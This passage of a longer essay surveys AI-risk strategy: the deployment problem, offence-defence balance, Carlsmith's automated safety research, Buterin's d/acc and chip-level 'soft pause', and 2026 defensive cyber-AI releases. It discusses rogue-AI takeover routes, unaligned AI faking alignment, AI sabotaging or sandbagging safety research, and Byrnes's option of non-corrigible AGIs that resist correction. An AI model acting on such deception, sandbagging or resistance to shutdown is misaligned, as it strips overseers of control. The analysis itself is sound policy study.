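This leaves a developer with a hard choice once it has a powerful system it believes is safe. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, calls this the "deployment problem". In December 2022 he compared it to a race through a minefield in which a single mine can kill all the runners. A developer that hurries may set off a mine, but if it goes slowly, somebody less careful may get ahead and set one off.

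Karnofsky hopes that careful companies and governments will together always be able to contain the careless ones. They could either stop them from releasing an unaligned AI or stop that AI from causing a catastrophe. If the careful ones gave up AI altogether, the careless would probably end up with the stronger systems. A careful developer with a lead could use it to:

- do more alignment research than its customers demand, since a system that is safe enough to sell may still hide dangerous aims
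- measure the danger and demonstrate it to others
- make agreements with rivals, for example to let each company's AI look for signs of danger in the other's project
- share its safety methods widely while protecting its trained models from thieves
- help governments find dangerous projects
- release safe systems quickly, so that they can repair software and compete with unsafe ones

Part of Karnofsky's proposal goes beyond defence. He thought that in a dire situation governments might have to stop a dangerous project with sanctions, cyberattacks or even military force. These measures have the same problems as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, including false alarms and retaliation.

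In principle, a developer should release a defensive system if withholding it is riskier than releasing it. Suppose careless rivals have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a defensive system would reduce this to 7%. If the system itself has a 2% chance of causing one, releasing it lowers the total risk to about 9%. If that chance is 5%, releasing it raises the total to about 12%. The break-even point is just over 3%, and nobody can currently measure the danger of an AI system that precisely. Karnofsky expected developers to be biased towards believing that their own systems are safer than other people's.

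Karnofsky was working at Anthropic when Robert Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025. He thought humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, but still gave roughly even odds that things would go well if this recklessness continued. He also rejected the common view that all developers want to slow down but feel forced to race. If he is right about that, a careful developer cannot count on its rivals to welcome an agreement to slow down.

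### The offence-defence balance

Whether a careful developer can contain a careless one depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a given technology makes it easier and cheaper to attack or to protect. If a caretaker has to lock 200 doors every night and has a 1% chance of forgetting each one, a burglar who can try all the doors gets in on 87% of nights. If a device that checks the locks cuts the error rate to 0.1%, the burglar gets in on 18% of nights, and at 0.01%, on 2%.

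Attackers have an advantage in software because they need to find only one flaw, but easy and thorough checking can remove most of that advantage. Some people therefore hope that AI will favour defenders. It could examine huge amounts of code for flaws, or help to prove mathematically that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that enough of this work could radically improve the security of the world's computers.

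If an AI can take over the world with a single weapon, defenders have to be able to stop that weapon, however well they protect everything else. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, points out in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that a rogue AI could choose whichever attack gives it the greatest advantage. He fears that it could choose a disease, preparing a pathogen in secret and releasing it all at once, while the defenders still had to look for a cure. Countries rarely use biological weapons because the disease may spread to their own people, but an AI that intended to eliminate humanity would not have that concern.

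In an outbreak, speed matters more than thoroughness. If the number of infected people doubles every three days, it grows about a million-fold in the 60 days defenders might need to respond, but only about a thousand-fold if they respond in 30. AI may design a vaccine in hours, but factories still have to make it and clinics deliver it. Carlsmith's defences include cheap rapid tests, better protective equipment and ultraviolet light that disinfects the air. People could put much of this in place before an outbreak without knowing which disease to expect, which makes it a better answer to Bengio than a faster search for a cure.

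### Why the good systems might lose

Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, is much more optimistic. In a 2023 public debate, he argued that good people would use their powerful AI to stop bad people's AI. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, answered in *Munk AI debate* that this fails if nobody has solved alignment, because there will then be no powerful good AI to use. Bengio adds that a well-meaning owner does not guarantee a well-behaved AI.

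Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that good systems could lose even if they existed. One reason is that attack is easier than defence with some technologies. Another is that the people in charge of the good systems may not trust them, because an aligned AI and an unaligned one pretending to be aligned can look the same from outside. A cautious company will therefore limit what either can do and require a person to approve important actions. These limits make sense, but they slow down the defender, while an escaped AI can act without approval.

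In a later essay, *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, Byrnes describes how people fool themselves about this. When asked whether their AI helpers will be safe, they say that people will supervise them very closely. When asked an hour later whether the helpers can compete, they say that the helpers will think at enormous speed and draw on vast experience. The two answers may not both be true of the same system, because a person who has to understand every decision cannot keep up with a machine that makes thousands of them. Competition also pushes people to supervise less, since those who give their AI more freedom will gain an advantage.

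Byrnes also expects defenders to lack resources. Suppose safe AI systems have a hundred times as much computing power as an escaped one. If their owners use 99% of it to write software and answer customers, the amount left for defence only equals what the escaped system has. The defenders could switch more to defence in an emergency, but only if they notice it in time and the owners agree.

The law restricts defenders too. A security company's AI may protect its clients' computers but generally may not break into a stranger's computer to delete a rogue AI. Police usually have to wait for evidence of a crime and stay within their own country, and an army that acts in another country may start a war. A rogue AI can steal money, hack servers and blackmail people, and it could also gain influence legally, which would give the police no reason to act. But defenders have advantages that a rogue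 AI lacks, such as public money, openly employed staff and the help of officials. Governments could also give defenders more powers, although a law that lets defensive AI enter any computer would be dangerous.

Byrnes argues that defenders need to prevent unaligned AGIs from being built. If an attack could succeed within days, responding once it began would be too late. But prevention means acting against a developer that has not harmed anyone yet and may believe its system is safe.

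He doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He sees three measures that might:

- Somebody forcibly prevents anyone from creating AGI.
- People build friendly AGIs that are not "corrigible", meaning that they do not let people correct them or switch them off, and these defend the world on their own initiative.
- After a catastrophe caused by an AGI, people build a defence system on a massive scale against all AGIs.

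Byrnes thinks people are unlikely to carry out any of these measures, because safe and powerful AGIs are hard to build, responsible people are reluctant to use them aggressively, and small mistakes could be disastrous. The first measure would again mean a pivotal act or a worldwide halt. The third depends on a catastrophe that is bad enough to change politics but leaves enough people and institutions to build the defences.

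The second approach would avoid the handicaps of close supervision. In *Four visions*, Byrnes is strongly pessimistic that people with obedient AI helpers could defend themselves against a ruthless autonomous AGI. He thinks the danger is much less dire if the good AIs can develop technology, copy themselves and improve themselves without waiting for people. But the whole future would then depend on those AIs having good values, and people could not correct a mistake. He adds that most people would presumably not want this arrangement.

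Byrnes's argument is more effective against the claim that ordinary defensive measures could make the world permanently safe than against Christiano's weaker claim that they would greatly reduce the risk. Defences that stop nine attacks out of ten leave a serious danger if attacks keep coming, but they give people more time to solve alignment or agree on limits. Byrnes could answer that one successful attack may be catastrophic, and that the extra time is useful only if the yearly risk keeps falling.

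### How much stronger do the defenders have to be?

Defenders can win even where attack is easier if they are much more capable than the attacker. Suppose they must be ten times as capable to hold off an attack, and the capability of the best AI doubles every four months. They then need a lead of a little over three doublings, or about 13 months. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure capability on such a simple scale, but the example shows how the lead defenders need depends on the balance between attack and defence and on the speed of progress.

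| Advantage the defenders need | Lead needed if capability doubles every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as capable | 12 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| 10 times | 40 months | 13 months | 3.3 months |
| 100 times | 80 months | 27 months | 6.6 months |

Recent leads of roughly four to seven months over open-weight and Chinese models would be enough in only some of the cases in the table. Faster AI progress turns the same lead into a larger advantage in capability, but it also leaves less time to repair old machines and build vaccine factories, and that work does not speed up just because the AI gets smarter.

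Some people expect the first superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage, a view Miotti calls the "dominance doctrine". If they are right, defence by many actors would last only until one of them, safe or unsafe, built superintelligence.

Solving alignment might not remove the danger. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a world in which many people control obedient AGIs that will soon be able to improve themselves. An owner who attacked first would probably win, by hiding while the AGI rapidly increased its intelligence and weapons. Vicious people would then defeat decent people who hoped for peace. The author later added that this danger seems so obvious that the first groups to control an AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spreads.

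This argument assumes that an AGI can hide while it grows, and that it can start small and still beat a much larger defender. Monitoring large data centres would make hiding harder, and safe systems that had already used up the free energy would slow the AGI's growth. But these measures have to be in place before the first attack. The attacker needs to succeed only once, so defenders cannot rely on punishing it afterwards.

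### Gradual danger and the "sweet spot"

Small improvements can add up only if the takeoff is slow enough for safety work to keep pace with AI. Carlsmith describes this as a contest between two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up research that makes AI more capable. In the other, which he calls "AI for AI safety", people use AI they can safely control to improve alignment, measure risk, harden the world against attack and help slow AI development. This is narrower than d/acc, Vitalik Buterin's programme of speeding up protective technologies of every kind, because it concentrates on the alignment problem.

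Suppose, on an invented scale, that the best AI is ten points below the level at which people could no longer control it. AI research raises the best AI by three points a month, and safety research raises that level by two. At those rates, the AI becomes uncontrollable after ten months. It stays controllable if safety research also reaches three points a month, or if an agreement slows AI research to two. The two remedies can help each other. For example, AI systems might design inspection methods that make a slowdown easier to verify.

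Carlsmith thinks there may be a "sweet spot", in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but not to disempower humanity, given the precautions people take. If people are willing to slow down only for a limited time, this may be the best time to do it. They would have less AI labour to use in an earlier pause, and in a later one they would be working with systems that could already defeat them. He acknowledges, however, that developers who race ahead and promise to slow down at the last moment may not do so. Earlier attempts at restraint might also make later ones easier, by giving governments practice.

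The sweet spot may not exist, or the best systems may pass through it too quickly for anyone to benefit. Carlsmith considers three objections to be the most fundamental:

- People may be unable to tell good safety research from bad, and therefore unable to get good research out of their AI systems.
- An AI that seeks power may deliberately do safety research badly while helping to make AI more capable.
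- Any AI capable enough to help a great deal may also be capable of taking over, so people would have to align it before they could use it.

The first objection challenges Christiano's belief that checking is easier than finding. Many answers in programming are easy to check, because people can run the program. A claim that an AI far beyond human ability will remain aligned is much harder to check, because people can't safely test it by giving the AI that much power. Carlsmith also worries that the abilities needed for safety work will arrive after those needed for general AI research, that too little time will remain, and that companies will devote too little of their AI labour to safety. He is still optimistic enough about automated alignment research to think that giving up on it now would be extremely foolish.

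One reader objected that Carlsmith's two lines, the capability of the best AI and the limit of what people can make safe, describe a single developer, while humanity's survival depends on every developer's lines. Carlsmith replied that he had acknowledged this complication but left it out to keep the model simple. It matters here because a careful company could stay within its safe limit while a careless one went past its own. In that case, AI for AI safety helps only if the careful company's methods spread to the others or its systems can stop what the others build.

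Carlsmith notes in passing that some defences could also destabilise Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Much better cybersecurity would protect the world from escaped AIs, but it would block mild forms of sabotage and might leave a frightened government with only violent ones.

### Evidence that would favour each side

Software is the easiest place to observe the balance between attack and defense, because attackers and defenders already use AI there. If the number of serious flaws in important systems fell year after year while hacking tools improved, Christiano's account of free energy would look much stronger. Byrnes would look right if AI found flaws quickly but hospitals and power companies took months to repair them. Success in software would not show that defense works against biological attacks, where defenders need physical equipment and the first failure may be the worst.

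Researchers can also test whether people can check an AI's safety research. They could ask a model to plant subtle errors in some alignment papers and see how often reviewers find them, with and without help from other AI systems. If reviewers consistently caught a high share of the errors, that would support Christiano and weaken Carlsmith's worry about sabotage. If a model kept performing below its real ability during training and its developers didn't notice, that would be evidence against Christiano's claim that training selects against systems that hold back.

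The freedom that companies and governments give defensive systems would also be evidence. Byrnes's worry about trust would matter less if they let well-tested systems isolate an infected network within seconds and reserved a larger share of computing power for emergencies. If every such action had to wait for approval from a manager or a court, the defenders' greater strength would help less.

A series of small failures that people caught and repaired would suggest that danger arrives gradually. A long period without failures is harder to interpret, because the defences may be working, the AI systems may not yet be capable of serious harm, or an unaligned system may be waiting until it can win.

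## Defensive acceleration: Buterin's d/acc and the problem of short timelines

Defences against an engineered disease or a rogue AI work best if people build them before the attack, so somebody has to choose years ahead which ones to build. In a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, Nick Bostrom suggested slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones, so that the defences arrive first. He called this "differential technological development". He thought people probably could not stop a technology with large commercial potential, but they could influence the order in which technologies arrive.

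Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned this rule into a political programme in November 2023. The investor Marc Andreessen had just published a manifesto in favour of faster technological progress. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agreed that technology had done enormous good, but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed, and that companies seeking profit will not find the right direction on their own. He noted that the ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and that solar panels became cheap because people worried about the climate for decades and paid for the research.

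One reader replied that people had lived with smog and acid rain for years before fixing them. A superintelligence might not give people that long.

### What the name means

Buterin calls his programme d/acc. The "acc" comes from effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants to speed up technology in general. The "d" stands for "differential", "defensive", "decentralised" and "democratic". The first two mean speeding up defensive technologies more than others, and the last two mean that protection should not depend on handing more power to a central authority.

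Buterin thinks these aims support one another, and his favourite example is Switzerland. It gives its provinces a lot of power and decides major questions by referendum, and it can do this partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. He expects people to fight until the strongest rules everyone in places where attack is easy.

A year later, Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, tested the idea by dropping one part at a time.

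- **Without defence**, everybody gets powerful technology, including attackers. This may prevent one group from ruling the world, but there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody who offers protection and then never gives up power. It also does nothing to stop AI systems from disempowering people.
- **Without decentralisation**, a central authority protects everybody, but the authority may itself be the source of the danger. Buterin points to the COVID-19 pandemic, which research funded by several governments may have started, and during which the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air.
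- **Without acceleration**, people lose the benefits of progress, and whoever secretly cheats gets ahead. He accepts that restraint can work for a while, as it has with the spread of nuclear weapons, but not for ever.

Buterin mostly accepts the claim that others will build it anyway, but he uses it as a reason to build protection, whereas Altman and Aschenbrenner used it as a reason to reach superintelligence first. The claim will cause him trouble later, because a pause in AI development also rewards those who cheat.

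### Plans that need the good side in charge

Buterin complained that too many plans to save the world give a few people extreme power and hope they use it wisely. OpenAI's board had just tried to fire Altman on the basis of information it kept secret, and most of the staff had sided with Altman. Buterin saw the board as a well-meant safeguard that left key decisions to five people who answered to nobody.

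Buterin has the same objection to a pivotal act and to a proposed multinational consortium that alone would build advanced AI, which he thinks would turn into a minimal world government. He argues that people do not trust any institution with that much power. In nine social media polls, he asked whether people would prefer one group to have a monopoly on advanced AI with a ten-year head start, or a ten-year delay for everybody. The groups included a company, a government and an international body. A majority chose the delay in every poll, by at least two to one in seven of them.

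The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen was not surprised by the poll results. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), he points out that people who follow Buterin tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run money, so one would expect them to dislike central control. The polls are therefore weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

Universal surveillance might stop small groups from building dangerous technology, but Buterin rejects that too. Emperors had limited attention, so people far from the capital had some practical freedom. AI could remove that limit by analyzing everything the cameras and microphones collect, and a few hundred officials could control a whole country. Buterin fears such a regime would never fall, because its opponents would have nowhere to regroup.

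But Buterin also doubts that many competing AIs would keep one another in check. Ethereum's developers had to work hard to prevent any one program from dominating their network, and the largest program's share fell from above 70% to under 45%. He expects a balance among superintelligent AIs to be much less stable, because the strongest might improve itself until the others couldn't catch up. Nielsen agreed, since a single winner often takes most of the market in information industries.

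Buterin concedes that someone will eventually build a superintelligence unless a world government can find every small group working on its own GPUs, and that people using ordinary tools could not match it. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument, but Buterin answers that people should become more capable themselves. They would start with AI tools that respond constantly to their users, move on to brain-computer interfaces, and perhaps eventually upload their minds.

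That route is at least as demanding as the one MIRI's leaders now favour, which also relies on enhancing people. It also has to keep pace with AI companies, which surgery and medical trials do not slow down. Buterin wants an open-source movement to lead it, so that nobody controls the devices. Nielsen is more pessimistic, because only a tiny fraction of people can rewrite open-source software, and the rest depend on what the toolmakers provide.

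### Four fields of defence

The part of the programme that people can begin now covers four fields. Buterin separates cyber defence from information defence by asking whether reasonable people would agree on who the attacker is. They agree that a thief who breaks into a digital wallet is the attacker, but they disagree about what counts as misinformation.

| Field | What it protects against | Some of Buterin's examples |
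|---|---|---|
| Physical | War and disaster, including the loss of supplies | Satellite internet, ways to live without long supply chains |
| Biological | Natural and engineered diseases | Air filters, rapid tests, vaccines that many places can make |
| Cyber | Theft and sabotage through computers | Secure chips in phones, hardened operating systems, mathematical proofs about software |
| Information | Deception and manipulation | Prediction markets, warnings about scams, notes that correct misleading posts |

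In 2025 he matched three of these fields to ways an AI might take over the world. It could hack computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or distrust one another. These three routes leave out an AI that gains money and influence legally, a case Byrnes worried about, and one that controls the robots in factories and armies.

Buterin's most detailed example is a pandemic in 2042. Monitoring wastewater and social media has already stopped two outbreaks early, but this one looks worse, and prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put the chance of at least 10,000 cases at 60%. Scientists have published the virus's genetic sequence, and a software update lets pocket air testers detect it from a single breath or fifteen minutes of room air. Instructions for a vaccine that any modern medical facility can make will follow within weeks. Filters and ventilation protect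 even people who do nothing.

About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home when they test positive. Two months later the outbreak is over, although simulations suggest that twenty years earlier the disease might have been five times as bad as COVID-19.

Some invented numbers show why he needs several layers. Suppose each infected person would normally infect four others, clean air halves that to two, and those who follow the advice pass the virus to nobody. Starting from a thousand cases, the number of new cases after ten rounds of infection would be:

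| Defences in place | People each case infects | New cases in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| Clean air only | 2 | about a million |
| Masks and staying at home only | 1.6 | about 110,000 |
| Both | 0.8 | about 107 |

The two layers stop the outbreak only in combination, and the result is fragile. If masks and staying at home prevented only two thirds of the infections that careful people would otherwise cause, each case would infect 1.2 others and the outbreak would keep growing. With these numbers, the precautions have to prevent at least 83% of those infections.

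This is a d/acc case, and not only good public health, because no official has to order anyone to do anything. Most of the protection is in the buildings, and people can check the designs of the testers and vaccines for themselves. But an enemy that knew about the filters might choose a disease that does not spread through the air, or release several diseases at once.

### Who pays for protection?

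Some of this work began before d/acc had a name. Two organisations, CryptoRelief and Balvi, grew out of a large accidental windfall in the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu in 2021. CryptoRelief responded to the COVID-19 crisis and then built up medical research in India. Balvi has paid for research on germ-killing ultraviolet light, air filters in India, Sri Lanka and the United States, cheap tests, vaccines, and a system that searches public data for signs of epidemics. It requires the projects it funds to be open source.

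Buterin's d/acc gained a wider following in 2024. Entrepreneur First, which helps people find co-founders and start companies, set up a defensive technology programme called def/acc, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours advertised when it interviewed Buterin that year. Ethereum's conference, Devcon (2024), included a one-day d/acc summit on 14 November, with subjects from biological defence to secure software. More recently, Buterin committed $40 million to secure hardware, biological defence and cybersecurity, according to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*, an Argentine report from October 2026.

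In January 2025, Buterin also cited as progress the spread of open-source vaccines, growing interest in indoor air quality, and government identity systems that let people prove a fact about themselves without revealing the rest. These are signs of activity, but they do not yet show that the world is harder for an attacker to damage.

Nielsen thinks d/acc doesn't explain how to make safety profitable. Safety is often a public good, meaning people benefit whether or not they pay, so markets supply too little of it. The makers of COVID-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and Nielsen suggests the world would have been better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much.

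Buterin has worked on this problem for years. One of his methods, quadratic funding, divides a pool of money among projects according to how many people donate to each and how much they give. The formula adds up the square roots of the donations and squares the total. A hundred people who give $1 each count for $10,000, while one person who gives $100 counts for $100. In practice the method favored popular projects, and obscure but essential software got nothing.

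Jurors in his newer method, "deep funding", answer smaller questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third and by how much. AI models compete to fill in the many comparisons jurors have no time for, and the method combines the models whose answers best match the jurors'. He prefers small questions because people are bad at answering large ones. In a well-known study, people offered to pay about $80 whether they were saving 2,000 birds or 200,000.

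Such methods may allocate money more sensibly, but somebody still has to provide it. A law that makes poor security expensive could do more than any donor to bring money in, and Buterin proposed one when he addressed short timelines.

### If superintelligence is five years away

In the story set in 2042, people have seventeen years to install the filters. AI safety researchers told Buterin that the real world probably doesn't have that long. They argued that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, good technology will come too late, and people also have to slow down the bad. Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his first essay, and admitted that the essay had offered only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. So he considered which rules he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence perhaps five years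 away.

Buterin had two worries about regulation. The first was that rules tend to fit the technology of the moment. SB-1047, a Californian bill that became the main American proposal in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a very strong model for $6 million. His second worry was that governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules, though he thinks militaries are the most likely source of a disaster.

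#### Liability

Buterin's milder proposal is to make people pay for the damage their AI causes. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI does. Users who fear a lawsuit will want AI that follows their instructions closely, and will avoid systems that act on their own. But users may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, so he would also hold AI developers and providers liable in proportion to how much control they keep.

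Buterin would also make the owners of hacked equipment liable, an idea few others have explored. If an AI took over a laboratory's machines and used them to do serious harm, the laboratory would have to pay. Hospitals, power companies and data centres would then have a financial reason to repair their systems before an attack, which partly answers Nielsen.

Liability works badly for the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose no more than it has, so its own expected loss is $100 million, a hundredth of the expected damage. After a disaster that killed everyone, there would be no one left to sue. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but an insurer can go bankrupt too. Buterin concedes that lawsuits would not restrain a military either.

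#### The soft pause

If Buterin were convinced that something stronger was needed, he would want the ability to cut the computing power available worldwide by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to allow time for urgent preparation. He calls this a "soft pause". He thinks a year of "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacent work. That may be true of decisions and software, but factories cannot make a hundred years' worth of air filters in one year.

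Governments could do this by registering AI hardware and verifying where it is. He prefers a design that builds the pause into the chips:

1. Manufacturers put a small secure chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices.
2. The hardware keeps running only if it receives three new signatures every week.
3. Three major international bodies each provide one signature, and at least one of the three has no ties to a military.
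4. The same signatures work for every machine, so the bodies cannot authorise one data centre without authorising all of them.
5. If any body withholds its signature, all this hardware stops.

It would be hard to exempt an army, because nobody can switch on one user's machines without switching on everyone's. Developers would lose very little until a crisis. Inspectors could check machines at random, and a weekly signature would annoy laptop owners so much that politicians would be unlikely to extend the scheme to them. Buterin also expects computing power to remain important however AI changes. If an escaped AI were fighting the people trying to stop it, cutting computing power by a factor of ten to a hundred could decide who won.

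The scheme needs a long head start, however, because old chips have no lock. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year, every new industrial chip has a lock from today, and the old chips keep running. After two years the old chips still provide a quarter of all computing power. A 90% cut becomes possible only after three years and four months, and a 99% cut after more than six and a half years. If superintelligence is five years off, governments would have to begin almost at once. Registering existing hardware could help, but inspectors would have to find the machines.

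Requiring all three signatures makes it easy to stop the machines and hard to keep them running by stealth, since an AI that wanted to continue would have to get all three bodies to sign or break the locks. But it also makes accidental shutdowns more likely. If each body has a one in a thousand chance of missing any given week's signature by mistake, the chance of an accidental shutdown of the world's data centres within a year is about 14%. A government that controlled one body could also threaten to switch off everybody's AI whenever it wanted a concession. Requiring only two of the three signatures would cut the yearly chance of an accidental shutdown to about one in 6,000, but a single body that saw the danger could no longer call a halt.

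A pause would also stop the defenders' machines. This is a serious problem for Christiano's plan, in which safe AI systems hold off unsafe ones. If a pause left 1% of the world's computing power running, and half of that was in a hidden data centre with tampered chips, the centre's owner would go from having 0.5% of all running computing power to having half of it.

### Has the collective halt come back?

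Buterin's soft pause needs chipmakers everywhere to cooperate and rival governments to trust three international bodies, so anyone who thinks the United States and China could never agree on a halt has the same reason to doubt they would agree on this. After Buterin's first essay, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27* described d/acc as an alternative to giving governments control of AI in return for protection. That description fits the 2025 version less well, because a few officials could stop most of the world's AI.

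Buterin's proposed halt still differs from the worldwide moratorium that Yudkowsky wants. It would last a year or two and spare ordinary computers, and governments could agree on it before they agreed that AI was dangerous. MIRI's "off switch" is closer to Buterin's proposal, because both would let governments build the means for a halt first and argue later about when to use them. But that argument could be slow, and officials would have to recognise a warning sign quickly enough for the pause to matter.

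Buterin wants the limits to bind everyone equally. He criticises Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States wins a decisive lead and then makes China accept limits, because it could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control. But he also says that when others hold back, whoever cheats gains an advantage. Locks on every new machine would make cheating harder, and a short pause would leave less time to profit from it, so he can consistently hold both positions if the pause stays short.

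Buterin calls liability and the pause stopgaps, since a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. He is conceding Yudkowsky's point that joint restraint only buys time. D/acc adds a list of defences to build in that time, so the value of the pause depends on whether those defences would work.

### When a shield is also a weapon

Many technologies can both protect and threaten people. Nielsen recalls that several countries have described their nuclear weapons as defensive. Calling a technology offensive if a group can use it to kill people doesn't help much, because a group can kill people by withholding a vaccine. He thinks it is often clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, though people who spread false theories often believe they are helping.

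Buterin had expected this objection, and replied that a principle can be useful even if some cases are unclear. People disagree about whether taxes reduce freedom, but they still find the word "freedom" useful. This is a fair reply for air filters, which are very hard to use in an attack, and for a proof that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, which does not help a hacker. It is less convincing for tools that search software for flaws, because an attacker can run the same search. The case for the programme is strongest for technologies like filters and proofs, and a funder could favour those.

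AI models themselves are harder to sort. In October 2026, Buterin supported the Chinese company Moonshot AI's decision to leave advanced hacking out of the training data for its model Kimi 3.1. iProUP reports that he argued that restricting what a model can do is much less harmful than restricting who may use it. He feared a society in which people's nationality and credentials decide how good an AI they can use, and he wanted people to have as much time as possible to check old code and prove new code correct. A month earlier, he had said he was betting about 90% of his wealth on AI favouring the defenders of cryptocurrency.

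Leaving a skill out of a model is a modest safeguard if anyone can download the model and retrain it. Buterin described having to retrain an open model for forbidden tasks as a "speed-bump". A model without hacking skills is also less useful to a defender who wants to test a network by attacking it.

### Defences against something much cleverer

Nielsen's main doubt is about what he calls "recipes for ruin", simple technologies that could destroy civilisation but that nobody yet knows how to make. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. If some do, he thinks the only safe policy is probably not to discover them, and d/acc includes no plan for that. A superintelligence might find such a recipe even if people had agreed not to look.

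The same doubt came up in 2025, in the debate over *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, summarised it as superhuman AI arriving by 2027 and either utopia or human extinction by 2030. His counterarguments relied heavily on defensive technology. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay for discussion in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, where it drew dozens of comments.

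One participant thought a superintelligence would find a better way to kill people than any they could prepare for, and also asked who would make the defences. By then AI systems would be designing the filters, vaccines and security software, and in the scenario the best of those systems are secretly on the same side. They could fail to produce the defences that would stop them, or produce poor ones. Buterin's hopes would require many strong AIs to be truly independent of one another, and he had already written that such a balance is unstable.

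This objection is much weaker against defences that people install before AI systems do most of the work, or can check without trusting the designer. Anyone can measure how much virus a filter removes. A small, simple program can check a mathematical proof about software, whoever wrote the proof. Early, checkable defences therefore keep their value even if later AI systems are untrustworthy, though they protect only against attacks that somebody thought of.

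The technologist Ramez Naam shares Buterin's wish to spread AI widely, and thinks concentrated power is the greatest risk. But Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, says he would change his mind if he believed an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Yudkowsky believes that, so the two disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do. Buterin is somewhere in between. He takes extinction seriously, and proposed the soft pause for cases where defence alone is too slow.

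### The argument over "Plan C"

By the end of 2026, Buterin was arguing directly with people who want the careful companies to win. Scott Alexander had criticised the view that AI companies and their worried employees should stop now, whatever their rivals do, which he named SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger thezvi explains that Alexander's first choice, "Plan A", is a worldwide pause. Alexander thinks it probably won't happen, and that many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on a fallback, "Plan C".

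In Plan C, the good companies build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) called this functionally the same as the openly domineering plans of some American technologists. Both rest on the argument that powerful AI is dangerous, that we are the good side, and that we should therefore hurry. He claimed only medium confidence in his view.

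According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin objects that Plan C rests on uncertain assumptions. The leader must be able to align a powerful system, separate its abilities from its safety, and stay in control under great pressure. Buterin also objects that if several companies adopt the plan, they could race one another. Each would claim to be protecting the public but would begin to see a competitor's speed or weaker safeguards as a threat. Keeping the lead would reward secrecy, and the companies would trust fewer people.

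The worry about a race among careful companies resembles Critch's argument about pivotal acts, but it applies even to companies with no plan to attack anyone. The early rivalry between OpenAI and DeepMind is an example, since the leaders of both said they cared about safety.

Alexander can still ask what happens if the careful companies stop and the others don't. Buterin's answer is to spread defensive tools until no single organisation has a decisive advantage, which depends on the defences arriving in time. He has also suggested a "transparent sandbox", in which several countries would each physically hold part of a powerful model's trained parameters so that, as with the weekly signatures, nobody could use the model alone. The sandbox would also need governments to cooperate before the race was over, and a company that thought it was winning would have little reason to hand over its model's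 parameters.

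## Giving defenders powerful cyber AI first: the test of 2026

Buterin's programme works only if defences arrive before the attackers' tools. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI tried to make that happen for software. Each had trained models that were unusually good at finding security flaws, and each gave selected defenders more access to these abilities than it gave the public. This was the first large trial of the idea, which Karnofsky and Christiano had defended in theory, that careful developers can use their lead to protect people from whatever others release next.

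### Who got the models, and on what terms

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected other developers to build equally capable models soon, and feared that some would be careless with them.

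The company therefore gave the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Their task was to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

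On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet security requirements first, and a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

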